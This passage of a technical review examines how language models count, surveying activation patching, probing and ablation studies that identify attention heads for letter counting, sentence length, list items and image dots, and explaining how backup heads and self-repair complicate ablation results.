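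That split does not remove every shortcut. A word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one, so a probe can predict the count partly from word length. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured this problem in 16 open-weight models. In an ordinary letter-counting task, hidden-state probes beat the best prediction from simple properties of the word in only 2 models. Balancing the lengths was not enough, because much of the answer could also be predicted from the requested letter and the number of repeated letters. After the team controlled for all three, probes beat the word-only baseline in 14 of the 16 models. So the models seem to encode something about letter counts, but the high probe scores in Datta and colleagues' study probably overstate how much.

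### Small effects scattered across many heads

To find the heads that carry the count, Datta and colleagues used activation patching. They paired a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" with a corrupted version in which they had changed the word, the letter or both. They then copied activations from the original run into the corrupted one, one component at a time, and measured how far the preference for the original answer returned. If Δ is the score (logit) of the original answer minus the average score of the two likeliest alternatives, then

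restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ original − Δ corrupted)

A value of 1 means the copied activation fully restored the preference, and 0 means it had no effect. The team kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct answer to the original prompt and the corruption lowered Δ by more than 0.5. For a model that nearly always answers "1", many of those correct answers are probably "1". The patching results therefore cover only selected prompts from a task the models usually fail.

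No head had a strong and consistent effect. Restoration of less than 5% was scattered across many layers, and the team found no head whose attention pattern suggested that it specialised in moving letter information to the answer. The paper also mentions inspecting heads with restoration of at least 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% figure unless the two figures were averaged differently. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

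Some late components seemed to work against the correct answer. The team used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and the last two MLPs by about 8 and 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost the whole effect, about 7.5 points. Patching gave some support for this, since copying the output of one late attention head in Qwen weakened the preference for the correct answer by 10 to 15%.

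However, the logit-lens analysis used only prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap between the correct and wrong answers had to favour the wrong one by the final layer. The gap also widens when the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct answer loses none. A model that had no usable count and settled on "1" in its last layers would produce a similar pattern. The analysis shows where the wrong answer wins, but it is weaker evidence that the correct answer was ahead in earlier layers.

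### A working sum or a failure to assemble the count

The weak, scattered effects of single heads are compatible with two explanations. The models might count by adding up small contributions from many heads, much as Haiku's early heads do for line position. Or the heads might carry fragments of information that never combine into a usable count.

For letter counting as a whole, the second explanation fits better, because a working sum should produce correct answers and these models answer at close to chance. Datta and colleagues also suggest that the scatter across heads may lead to weak or incomplete aggregation. They found that accuracy fell as words were split into more tokens, as it would if the models had trouble combining the parts. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and Uzan and Pinter (2026) found in *CharBench* that word length and the true count predict errors better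 than tokenization does.

Garcia provides better evidence by training a small update to the query and value matrices of the attention heads in Qwen3-8B. After training on a mix of object counting, letter counting and addition, the model answered correctly in free text 83.1% of the time. For letter counting, the median rank of the correct digit among all possible next tokens improved from 32,265 to 16. Since the update changed only attention, the original heads may have failed to deliver the count in a usable form. But training could also have created a new route for the count, so this doesn't prove what the original heads were doing.

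The failure might also occur after the model has assembled the count. Datta and colleagues describe the drop in probe accuracy at the end of the prompt as moderate. In a separate task, counting repeated words, Venkatesh found that attention was spread over the list almost equally in prompts that models failed and prompts they handled well, and traced the errors to a late MLP.

Patching heads in groups would distinguish a working sum from a failed one. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies long-context counting, ranks the heads, removes larger and larger groups of them at the point where the model answers, and compares each group with random groups matched for the number of heads in each layer. Researchers could adapt this design to letters by choosing pairs of words with different counts but similar lengths and numbers of repeated letters. They would rank the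 heads on some of the pairs, then, on the rest, copy the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 heads together from one word's run into the other's.

If the heads form a working sum, the answer should move steadily towards the count of the copied word, and much faster than with random groups of heads. This should hold even when the copied word is new, as long as the count is the same. If the parts are never combined, the ranked groups should do little better than random ones until the researchers have copied nearly every head. The answer will then change regardless, because the patched run nearly matches the run it was copied from. The test also needs a model that counts letters well above chance, or there would be no working sum to find.

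A second experiment could locate the failure in models that count badly. On prompts that a model gets wrong, researchers could insert the average activation for the correct count at the final token, about halfway through the network. If the model then answered correctly, the heads would have failed to move the correct count to the final token. If it still answered "1", the later layers would be at fault.

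## Counting items and counting down, where fewer heads stand out

No single head has much effect on letter counting. But when a model has to stop at a target length or report how many items a list contains, researchers have found small groups of heads, sometimes only one or two, that clearly matter more than the rest. Whether this conflicts with the findings on Haiku depends on what those heads do. A model has to form a count before it can compare it with a target or report it, and a few heads could do the comparing or reporting even if many heads formed the count.

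### Writing a sentence of a set length

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model, prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets below 11 words, almost all of its sentences were exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was still under four words when the target was 24.

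To find where the model uses the target length, the team paired prompts that differed only in that number. Suppose one prompt asks for 12 words and the other for 8, and the model's two sentences begin with the same seven words. The team cut the 12-word sentence off after the seventh word, copied activations from the 8-word prompt into the 12-word prompt, and recorded the score for the final word, "telescope", as the next word. A high score meant the model was now ready to finish at 8 words. They repeated this at each layer, separately for the number and for the token "-word" after it.

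Copying the activations at "-word" began to work at around layer 4 and almost entirely stopped working after layer 18. So some component has moved the target length from the number to "-word" by about layer 4, and layer 18 is the last to read it there. Copying just before the drop still worked, even though it was too late to change what earlier layers had read, so what layer 18 reads must account for much of the effect.

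The team then looked for the heads responsible. For every head in layer 18, they measured the size (norm) of the vector it carries from "-word" to each later token. Only three of the layer's 64 heads were noticeably above zero: L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30, where the numbers give the layer and the head. L18H28 contributes most fairly early in the sentence and then fades, L18H24 picks up around the middle, and L18H30 is strongest right at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and peaks just before the target length, which is why Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. (The plot gives positions as fractions of the sentence, so it cannot separate a head that responds three words before the end from one that responds three-quarters of the way through.)

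The three heads have more in common with Haiku's boundary heads than their number. In Llama, groups of eight heads share their keys and values, and all three countdown heads belong to the same group. They therefore get the same value vector v from "-word". What head h carries from there to token i is

aₕ(i) Oₕ v

where aₕ(i) is the head's attention to "-word" and Oₕ is its output matrix. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so v stays the same while the sentence grows. Only the attention weight changes, and this part of the head's output just lengthens and shortens along a fixed direction. Like a single boundary head, a single countdown head would therefore confuse some positions that the three together can tell apart.

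### Targets that the prompt does not state

The countdown heads also work with lengths that the model has to infer. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model prompts containing random strings in base64, which writes binary data as ordinary characters. The first two strings had the same length, and the researchers tested where the model would end the third. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with those from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted an end close to the shorter length, nearly as accurately as it did on the shorter-string prompt itself. The target length is therefore available at the delimiter that ends each string, much as Haiku stores the line width on newline tokens.

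The keys at these delimiters resemble the keys at "-word". The team compared keys from base64 strings, DNA sequences and requests for a k-word sentence, matching each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another with the most similar key. The matching lengths, measured in characters, bases and words, fell close to a straight line (r² between 0.93 and 0.97).

The queries at successive positions in the third string lie on a similar curve. For L18H24 and L18H30, a query is most similar to the key whose target length equals the current position. L18H28's queries are offset to match keys for longer targets, so it responds earlier. The similarities also show ringing, but the alignment between keys and queries is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because Haiku's boundary heads use the same arrangement.

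To see where else the model counts down, the team built probes by taking layer 18's average attention output at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence and subtracting the average at all other positions. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. The probes gave high scores near the ends of DNA sequences, SHA-256 hashes (which have 64 characters), tweets quoted in news articles and table cells padded to a common width. Scores were also high in haikus, strings of coin tosses and numbers rounded to a set number of digits.

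These examples are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments with strings. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the high-scoring passages and the team picked out the interesting ones, so the list gives little indication of how often the probes respond to something else. The probes also use the combined attention output of layer 18, to which all 64 heads contribute. The keys provide independent support for the DNA example. The hash and table examples could be checked directly by measuring the three heads' own outputs and then removing the heads.

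### Where the position count comes from

The experiments show that each countdown head compares the target length, encoded in its key, with the current position, encoded in its query, and responds when the two are close enough. Dunefsky and colleagues do not trace how the position gets into the query. Any number of the more than 1,100 heads before layer 18 could contribute.

In Haiku, a few heads make a comparison that depends on a count assembled by many heads. If researchers had looked at only one layer of its boundary heads, line breaking would also have seemed to depend on about three heads.

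The search in Llama also covered only one layer and only what the heads carry from one token. It ranked heads by the size of their output, although a small vector in the right direction can matter more than a large one that later layers don't use. The heads that move the target length from the number to "-word" are still unidentified. The intervention shows that the information at "-word" matters, but the team did not ablate the three countdown heads, so the evidence for their role is the size, timing and geometry of their outputs.

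Because Llama's weights are public, others could extend the trace backwards. Apart from rescaling, a head's query is a sum to which each earlier head adds a part, as in the residual stream. Researchers could multiply each earlier head's output by L18H30's query matrix and measure how far it moves the query along the position curve. Llama would be counting in much the same way as Haiku if a dozen heads each supplied part of the movement. If one head supplied nearly all of it, the spread in Haiku would look less like a general rule.

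Perhaps no head supplies much of the count. Llama rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their tokens' positions in the text, so attention scores are sensitive to the distance between tokens. In both main experiments, the distance from the instruction grows with the position in the sentence or string, so the rotation could provide part of the count. Placing filler text of varying length between the instruction and the sentence would help separate the two explanations.

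### A running count in a list

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied how a count forms. They gave Qwen2.5-7B lists such as "apple, apple, apple" and asked how many items there were. To find the count encoded in each item's activations, they built CountScope, which copies those activations into a placeholder in a short, blank counting prompt and lets the model answer. If the model answers "3" when given the third apple's activations, those activations encoded a count of 3.

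They did carry such counts. For each of the first five items, the model gave the item's position with a probability of about 1.00, and for the eighth and ninth it was still 0.84. When the list's items were all different, the pattern was clear only up to the third item. Setting the final item's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct total by 0.95 on average.

The next experiment tested whether each item updates the count of the one before. The team copied the last k items of one list over the first k items of another. If the model simply continues from the copied count, its answer should be

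N(source) + N(target) − k

When Hasani and colleagues copied the last two items of a six-item list to the start of a five-item list, the predicted answer was 9. They scored the results by averaging the rise in probability for the predicted answer and the fall for the original one. The score was 0.90 when they copied two items and put the question before the list. It was only 0.23 when they copied one item, and it never exceeded 0.16 when the question came after the list. They describe the counter as memoryless, which fits the first condition well but the other two poorly.

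The commas also carry the count, often more clearly than the items. The third comma encodes 4, the number of the next item. Replacing the activations of every comma with those of the first comma reduced the probability of the correct answer by 0.75 for repeated items and 0.97 for mixed ones. The model therefore holds similar information at the items and the commas, yet damage to either can be enough to cause a wrong answer.

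Small counts appear in earlier layers than large ones. As the team copied activations from more and more layers, CountScope recovered the counts from 1 to 9 in order, between roughly layers 5 and 16. The counts would appear in this order if the model computed each one by updating the previous one. A layer processes all tokens in parallel, so if the fourth item's count depends on the third's, the model can only compute it in a later layer. Under this explanation, counting nine items takes at least eight updates in successive layers, and therefore at least eight heads, even if each layer uses only one.

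Depth limits how far a transformer can count when it passes the count along from item to item. Haiku's heads instead measure position relative to the last newline, so its residual stream carries an approximate character count of up to 150 after two layers. Hasani and colleagues' conclusion that depth fundamentally limits how far a transformer can count is therefore too strong. They did not search for the heads behind Qwen's running count, and they note that nobody has yet found the complete circuit.

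### Partial counts and their sum

When an answer has to be longer than one number, individual heads become easier to see. In a second paper from the same group, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, divided long lists into parts with vertical bars. They told the model to write down the count for each part and then add the counts up. Both halves of the method turned out to be necessary, as the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B shows:

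| List | Answer | 11–20 items | 41–50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | Total only | 38% | 0% |
| Undivided | Steps, then total | 45% | 0% |
| Divided | Total only | 20% | 1% |
| Divided | Steps, then total | 95% | 24% |

Dividing the list without writing out the steps made the model worse on the shorter lists. The earlier paper suggests a reason. When the final items of two lists were swapped, the answer tended to follow the largest count anywhere in the list, not always the count at the end. In a divided list, the running count restarts after each bar, so the largest count is the size of the biggest part. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 13% of Qwen's wrong answers and 43.6% of Llama3-8B's equaled the size of the biggest part.

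With the steps written out, the team could trace the count from the list to the partial counts and then to the total. As the model writes a partial count, it attends mainly to the last item and last comma of the corresponding part. The team then blocked one head at a time from attending to chosen tokens, a method called attention knockout. Head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for the partial counts, and head 1 in the same layer mattered most for the total.

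Neither head seems to do the counting itself. By the time head 13 acts, CountScope can already recover the partial count from the last comma, so the head moves a finished count to where the model writes it. Head 1 works with numbers that the model has already written. In a further test, the team swapped the activations behind one partial count between two answers, across layers 18 to 24. The first answer had counts of 7, 4 and 8, and the second had 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the middle counts changed the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, as expected if the model adds the numbers those activations carry.

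Most of the remaining errors came from counting the parts. Qwen got the partial counts right 53% of the time, but it added them correctly 86% of the time, whether or not the counts themselves were right.

Many heads attend strongly to the last items, but far fewer have an effect when blocked. Hasani and colleagues suggest that parallel pathways compensate when they block only one head. But a head may also attend to a token without taking the count from it, and then there would be nothing to compensate for. Blocking head 13 together with the other strongly attending heads would help decide between these explanations. If the others are backups, blocking them all together should have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each one alone.

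### Records scattered through a long text

A list puts its items side by side. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* uses a harder version of the task, with up to 20 short records about city scores scattered through essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. The main analysis covers Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, the paper divides the process into three stages:

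1. Form. The vectors at each record come to encode its running index, which is 1 for the first record, 2 for the second and so on.
2. Retrieve. At the token where the model must answer, certain heads attend to many of the records and bring their information together.
3. Consolidate. The later layers turn this information into a final answer.

For the first stage, the researchers replaced the records with ordinary text and restored the original activations at those positions, one layer at a time. Restoring them at the first layer removed about half of the error in the count. The effect fell below 5% past layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, so later layers depended little on those positions. The index is noisy, and although a regression recovered it well (R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma), a classifier that assigns each vector to the nearest average was right only 46% of the time in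 Qwen and 40% in Gemma.

To find the heads for the second stage, the researchers scored each one by how much attention it gives to the records and how evenly:

B = M exp(H) / N

M is the share of the head's attention that falls on the records, N is the number of records, and H is the entropy of the attention among them. exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to. A head that spreads 60% of its attention evenly over ten records scores 0.6. If that 60% all goes to one of the ten, the head scores 0.06.

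They then ablated the highest-scoring heads together, only at the answer token. These were the top 32 of 1,152 heads in Qwen, and in Gemma the top 6 of the 56 heads that can attend to the whole text, since its other heads attend only to nearby tokens. Qwen's answer changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count, or about five and a half for ten records, compared with 4.0% when they ablated equally many random heads in the same layers. Gemma's answer changed by an average of 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

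This is the best causal evidence in any of these studies that a limited set of heads matters for counting, because the researchers removed the whole set and compared the result with a suitable control. It doesn't show how much each of the 32 heads contributes. Each may be necessary, or a few may account for most of the effect. The researchers also measured the absolute change from the model's previous answer, which was often wrong. Even in texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten.

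Retrieval may also be part of forming the count. An even average over running indices, unlike one over identical vectors, depends on how many there are:

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

If every record encoded its index along one direction, a head that attended to all of them equally would write a signal that rises by half a step for each extra record. This would also help to explain a negative result in the paper. Shifting the last record's vector along the direction found by the regression did not reliably change the answer. With three records, moving one index by 1 changes the average by only a third. (The regression may simply have found a direction that the model does not use.)

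The evidence for the third stage is weaker than it appears. When the researchers copied the vector at the answer token between prompts with different counts, the prediction followed the copied vector in 95.8% of cases in Qwen and 100% in Gemma. These figures are for the final layer, where that vector almost fully determines the next token, so the test would give similar results for nearly any information that affects the answer.

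### Writing the items out first

When the same models reason in writing, they instead list the records one by one, and before each entry certain heads attend mainly to the next record in the text. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* ranks heads by this attention and ablates the top 128 in Qwen and the top 6 in Gemma. This raises failures to name the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for ablating random heads.

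The ablation raised the failure rate for final counts by 100 percentage points in both models, but ablating random heads also raised it by 36.7 and 56.7 points. The ablation applies to every later token, so small disturbances can accumulate over a long answer, which makes the effect on the next record a cleaner measure.

The models track their position in the list with something like the running count found in the work on repeated apples. The researchers removed explicit numbering from the written reasoning and copied the activations of one entry over those of the entry before it. Qwen then skipped ahead to the record after the copied one in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. In a control that copied each entry's activations onto itself, Qwen skipped ahead in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. However, the copied activations contain a record's content as well as its number, so the models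 may partly have been retrieving whatever comes after that city.

Once the list is complete, the original records matter much less than the list. Zeroing the records' activations left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while zeroing the list's activations reduced it to 1% and 15%. Writing a list lets a model find the records one at a time instead of bringing them all together at a single token, as it must when it answers at once. Which heads stand out therefore depends on how the model answers as well as on what it counts.

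### Counting dots in an image

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, must also turn objects into a number. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on white images with one to ten black dots, and it was right 76% of the time. They made pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, and copied activations from one to the other.

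Up to about layer 15, copying the image tokens was enough to change the answer. After that, their influence dropped sharply and the last token of the prompt had the most influence, peaking at layer 23. The number therefore moves from the image to the text between layers 15 and 22. This range overlaps with the layers that matter for partial counts in Qwen2.5-7B, whose language network has the same number of layers.

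Che and colleagues then copied the output of one head at a time, using 100 pairs of images, and measured how much the difference between the two answers' scores changed. Using a threshold of 0.05, they classed 43 of the model's 784 heads (5.5%) as important, though that number depends on the threshold.

To interpret these heads, the team translated each one's output into the tokens it most promotes. Some, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image and promote number words. The team calls these routing heads. Others, further on in the model, attend little to the image but still promote the right number. The team calls these aggregation heads because they seem to gather what earlier heads have written. One of the best aggregation heads, in layer 23, had the correct number as its top token only 32.9% of the time. The full model is right 76% of the time, so no such head could account for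 its accuracy without substantial contributions from other components.

The authors focus on the dominant heads and do not claim to have found a full circuit, which they consider out of reach for models of this size, partly because of backup heads. A head with a capable backup would show little effect when patched alone, so their list gives a lower bound on the number of heads involved.

Hasani and colleagues also applied CountScope to images, where the results were less clear than for text. The region around the last object usually carried the total, but nearby objects and the background carried some of it too. In the middle of three image sizes, background patches gave the correct count with a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the objects. Part of the count may form in the image encoder, before the language model's attention heads process the image. *Counting Circuits* makes a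 related objection to earlier work on such simple images, because a linear probe can recover the count from them with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed them. The objection applies less to CountScope, which relies on the model's own answer instead of a trained probe.

Some of the difficulty in both text and images arises after the model has represented the quantity. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports that linear probes recovered the number of stones on synthetic Go boards, even for counts well beyond the range the models saw in training. For text, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, trace failures on single-digit counts to the geometry of the readout, in line with Garcia's account.

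### Which stage the heads belong to

Researchers have found the smallest groups of heads when studying how models compare a count with a target or carry a finished count to the answer. For the step that forms the count itself, they have either found many heads, as in Haiku, or not searched for them. The written lists are a partial exception, since six heads in Gemma have a large effect on finding the next record, but that is only one part of keeping count.

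The numbers of heads in the table are not directly comparable. Some studies searched a whole model and others searched one layer. The figures of 32, 128 and 6 for the long-text experiments are how many heads the researchers chose to remove.

| Task | Model | Heads implicated | Method | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 in the first two layers | Direct contributions | Forming |
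| Approaching the end of a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sets of about 3 at several layers | Attention geometry and head outputs | Comparing |
| Sentence of a set length | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 3 in layer 18 | Patching at one token, then output norms | Comparing |
| Repeated items in a list | Qwen2.5-7B | None identified | Patching by token and layer | Forming |
| Partial counts and their sum | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 for each step, both in layer 22 | Attention knockout, one head at a time | Reading out |
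| Records in a long text, immediate answer | Qwen3-8B; Gemma-4-E4B | 32 of 1,152; 6 of 56 | Attention ranking, then group ablation | Reading out, perhaps also forming |
| Records in a long text, written list | Qwen3-8B; Gemma-4-E4B | 128 of 1,152; 6 of 56 | Attention ranking, then group ablation | Forming |
| Dots in an image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43 of 784 | Patching, one head at a time | Forming and reading out, not separated |
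| Letters in a word | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models | None with a strong, consistent effect | Patching, one head at a time | Reading out |

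## What ablation shows when many heads share a count

Most studies of counting heads have either ablated one head at a time or measured what heads write without removing any. If a model counts almost as well after losing a head, that single ablation can't show why. The head may have nothing to do with the count, or it may supply a small part of it, or a part that matters only in a certain range. Another head may carry the same information, or later heads may make up for the loss.

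### Four ways to share the work

Suppose several heads contribute to a model's estimate of a count. For any group S of these heads, let D(S) be the amount by which the estimate falls when researchers remove the whole group.

- In additive sharing, each head supplies a different part of the count and the model sums the parts. D(S) is the sum of the changes from removing each member of S alone.
- In redundancy, each head can supply the same information. D(S) is zero unless S includes every head that can supply it.
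- In joint necessity, the estimate depends on all the heads at once. Removing any one of them does as much damage as removing them all.
- In sequential refinement, a head in a later layer reads an earlier estimate and improves it. D(S) then depends on how the later head responds to a damaged estimate, so there is no fixed pattern.

Additive sharing, redundancy and joint necessity correspond to the ADDER, OR and AND gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use to describe circuits. For two heads, the difference between them comes down to one number, the interaction:

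I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

The interaction between two heads is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. It is zero when the heads share the count additively, positive when they are redundant and negative when both are necessary. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the effect of patching a group equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more heads. Scores for single heads contain none of these terms, so they can't predict the group's effect.

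### Three heads and a count up to 30

Three heads might add their outputs to represent a count that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30. Head A supplies the part of the count up to 10, head B the part from 10 to 20, and head C the part from 20 to 30. At a count of 17, A contributes 10, B contributes 7 and C contributes nothing.

If researchers set A's output to zero, the estimate is too low by 5 on average for counts below 10, and by 10 for all higher counts. The mean error is (5 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 8.3. Removing only B gives a mean error of (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5, and removing only C gives (0 + 0 + 5) / 3, or about 1.7. These three errors add up to 15. Removing all three heads together also gives a mean error of 15, because the estimate is then always zero and the average count is 15.

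The heads could instead be interchangeable copies, any one of which is enough, or the estimate could drop to zero if any head is missing.

| Heads removed | Additive sharing | Redundancy | Joint necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 1.7 | 0 | 15 |
| A and B | 13.3 | 0 | 15 |
| A, B and C | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Sum of the three single errors | 15 | 0 | 45 |

Removing all three heads together gives the same result in every case, so that result alone doesn't show how the heads share the work. Results from removing one head at a time aren't enough on their own either. If no single removal has an effect, the heads could be three copies or could have nothing to do with counting. Removing pairs wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because with three copies the damage appears only when all three are removed.

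Head C's small average is also misleading. Removing C causes a mean error of 5 for counts above 20, and an error of 10 at a count of 30. If the test lists had no more than 20 items, C would appear to do nothing. Similarly, removing a head that adds 3 to the estimate between 10 and 20, and nothing elsewhere, would cause a mean error of only 1 over the whole range. Researchers should therefore report the effect of an ablation separately for each range of counts.

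Researchers should also measure the estimate itself where they can, because heads that contribute additively may not appear to when only the model's behaviour is measured. In the earlier example of a line with 42 characters and a limit of 50, if two heads each contribute 2 to the count, removing one lowers the estimate to 40 and removing both lowers it to 38.

- If the next word needs 9 characters, removing either head makes the word seem to fit, and removing both changes nothing further. This looks like joint necessity.
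- If the word needs 12 characters, the decision changes only when both heads are gone. This looks like redundancy.
- If the word needs 4 characters, it fits in every case, and both heads look idle.

Heads add their outputs, so if three heads each wrote the full count along one direction, the sum would be three times the count, and removing one head would change it. For the copies to be interchangeable, later components must respond to the direction of the sum and not to its length. A model can have this kind of redundancy if it stores the count as a position along a curve, as Haiku does, but not if it stores the count as a plain number.

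### What to put in place of a head's output

The worked example replaced each head's output with zero. Researchers also replace it with the head's average output (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation), and these methods can give different answers about which head matters most. The table gives the mean errors for the three additive heads. In the resampled version, the replacement comes from a second count drawn at random from the same range, and when all three heads are ablated, they share one second count.

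| Heads removed | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| B | 5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| C | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| A, B and C | 15 | 7.5 | 10 |

Zero ablation makes head A look five times as important as head C. Mean and resample ablation rank A and C equally and put B first. A's output is 10 for two-thirds of all counts, so zero ablation mostly removes a constant. The other two methods keep that constant and remove only the part that varies with the count, which is usually the part of interest.

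With mean ablation, the errors from ablating each head alone add up to 8.8, but ablating the heads together gives an error of 7.5, even though the heads are perfectly additive. Replacing one head with its average can push the estimate up while replacing another pushes it down, so the two errors partly cancel. The signed changes at each count add up, but the average sizes of the errors may not.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. If m is the midpoint of a component's activations on the two prompts, Δ is the second activation minus the first, and v is the replacement value, the dose is

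λ = 2 (m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the first prompt's activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between the two prompts' values, and −1 gives it the second prompt's value. Suppose a counting head's activation is 10 on the first prompt and 6 on the second. Setting it to zero is a dose of −4, which moves the activation two and a half times as far as swapping in the second prompt's value would. For another pair of prompts, setting the activation to zero could be a mild dose, so an experimenter who always uses zero applies different strengths of intervention to different pairs.

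Larger changes also create larger interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction between a patched component and the information that bypasses it disappears when the later layers respond linearly. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of input moves the bypassing information, and the curvature of the later layers' response. In six heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the size of the patch. Replacing a count of 42 with 44 should therefore isolate each head's share better than replacing it with 0.

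Some ablations may not remove a count. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head's attention uniform but keeps what the head extracts from each token, and applies this to 4, 6 or all 8 of the heads in a layer, chosen at random. Each token then gets a share of 1/(i + 1), where i is the number of tokens before the current one. If the first token has a distinctive vector, its share of the output shrinks as the text gets longer, so the ablated head still carries information about position. That may not matter in a study of how models recover from corrupted text, but it would be a poor way to stop a head from counting.

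### Later heads that compensate

So far, removing a head has left the others unchanged. In a real transformer, later components read the altered residual stream, so their outputs may change too. When these changes make up for part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair.

The best-known case comes from indirect object identification. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Three heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that ablating all three reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' scores only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight previously identified backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual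 effects.

Even group ablation can therefore be misleading if the group leaves out the backup heads. Someone who ablated only the three name movers, one at a time and together, could conclude that the model hardly needs them.

The effect also appears in other tasks and models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suggested as the source of this compensation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models also compensate for the removal of single heads, across ordinary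 training text. The amount of this self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it restored more than had been lost.

Self-repair does not have to involve a backup. In some cases, a later component was already working against the ablated one and simply stops. Suppose an early head contributes 10 to a score. In one model, a later backup contributes nothing until the early head is gone, and then contributes 7. In another, a later counterweight always subtracts 7 when the early head is active and nothing when it is not. Removing the early head lowers the score by 3 in both models, but the other ablations tell them apart:

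| Heads removed | Change with a backup | Change with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | −3 | −3 |
| Later head | 0 | +7 |
| Both | −10 | −3 |

Both kinds of response seem to contribute in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the loss of the name movers to two heads that normally push against the copied name. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair is always the release of an influence that was there before the ablation. In four models judging whether statements were true or false, they measured how 81 later directions responded as they varied the dose. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

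contribution = own part + γλ

Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they supported the correct answer more as the original signal weakened. This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after damage, at least for this task. But it doesn't rule out backups in the ordinary sense. A head with an own part of 3.5 and a slope of −3.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 7 after a full swap, so it would look dormant until the intervention.

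Researchers can search for such heads by measuring every remaining head's effect before and after removing the main group, then ranking the heads by how much their effects grow. Gong and colleagues did this for the name movers. Their ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in the intact model, so better measurements there would not always help. In 12 further tests, however, the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair the head actually performed. The method is useful for finding candidates, but researchers then need to test them.

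None of these experiments involved counting. Most also measured effects on output scores, while Haiku's counting heads work in the first two layers and affect the output only through later components. Rushing and Nanda note that models don't seem to compensate when heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, are ablated, although they call this evidence anecdotal. Counting heads may be similar. Until someone ablates them in groups, it is unsafe to assume that they do or don't have backups.

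### Repair through rescaling

Normalisation can produce apparent self-repair even if other heads don't compensate. Before the output layer, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger.

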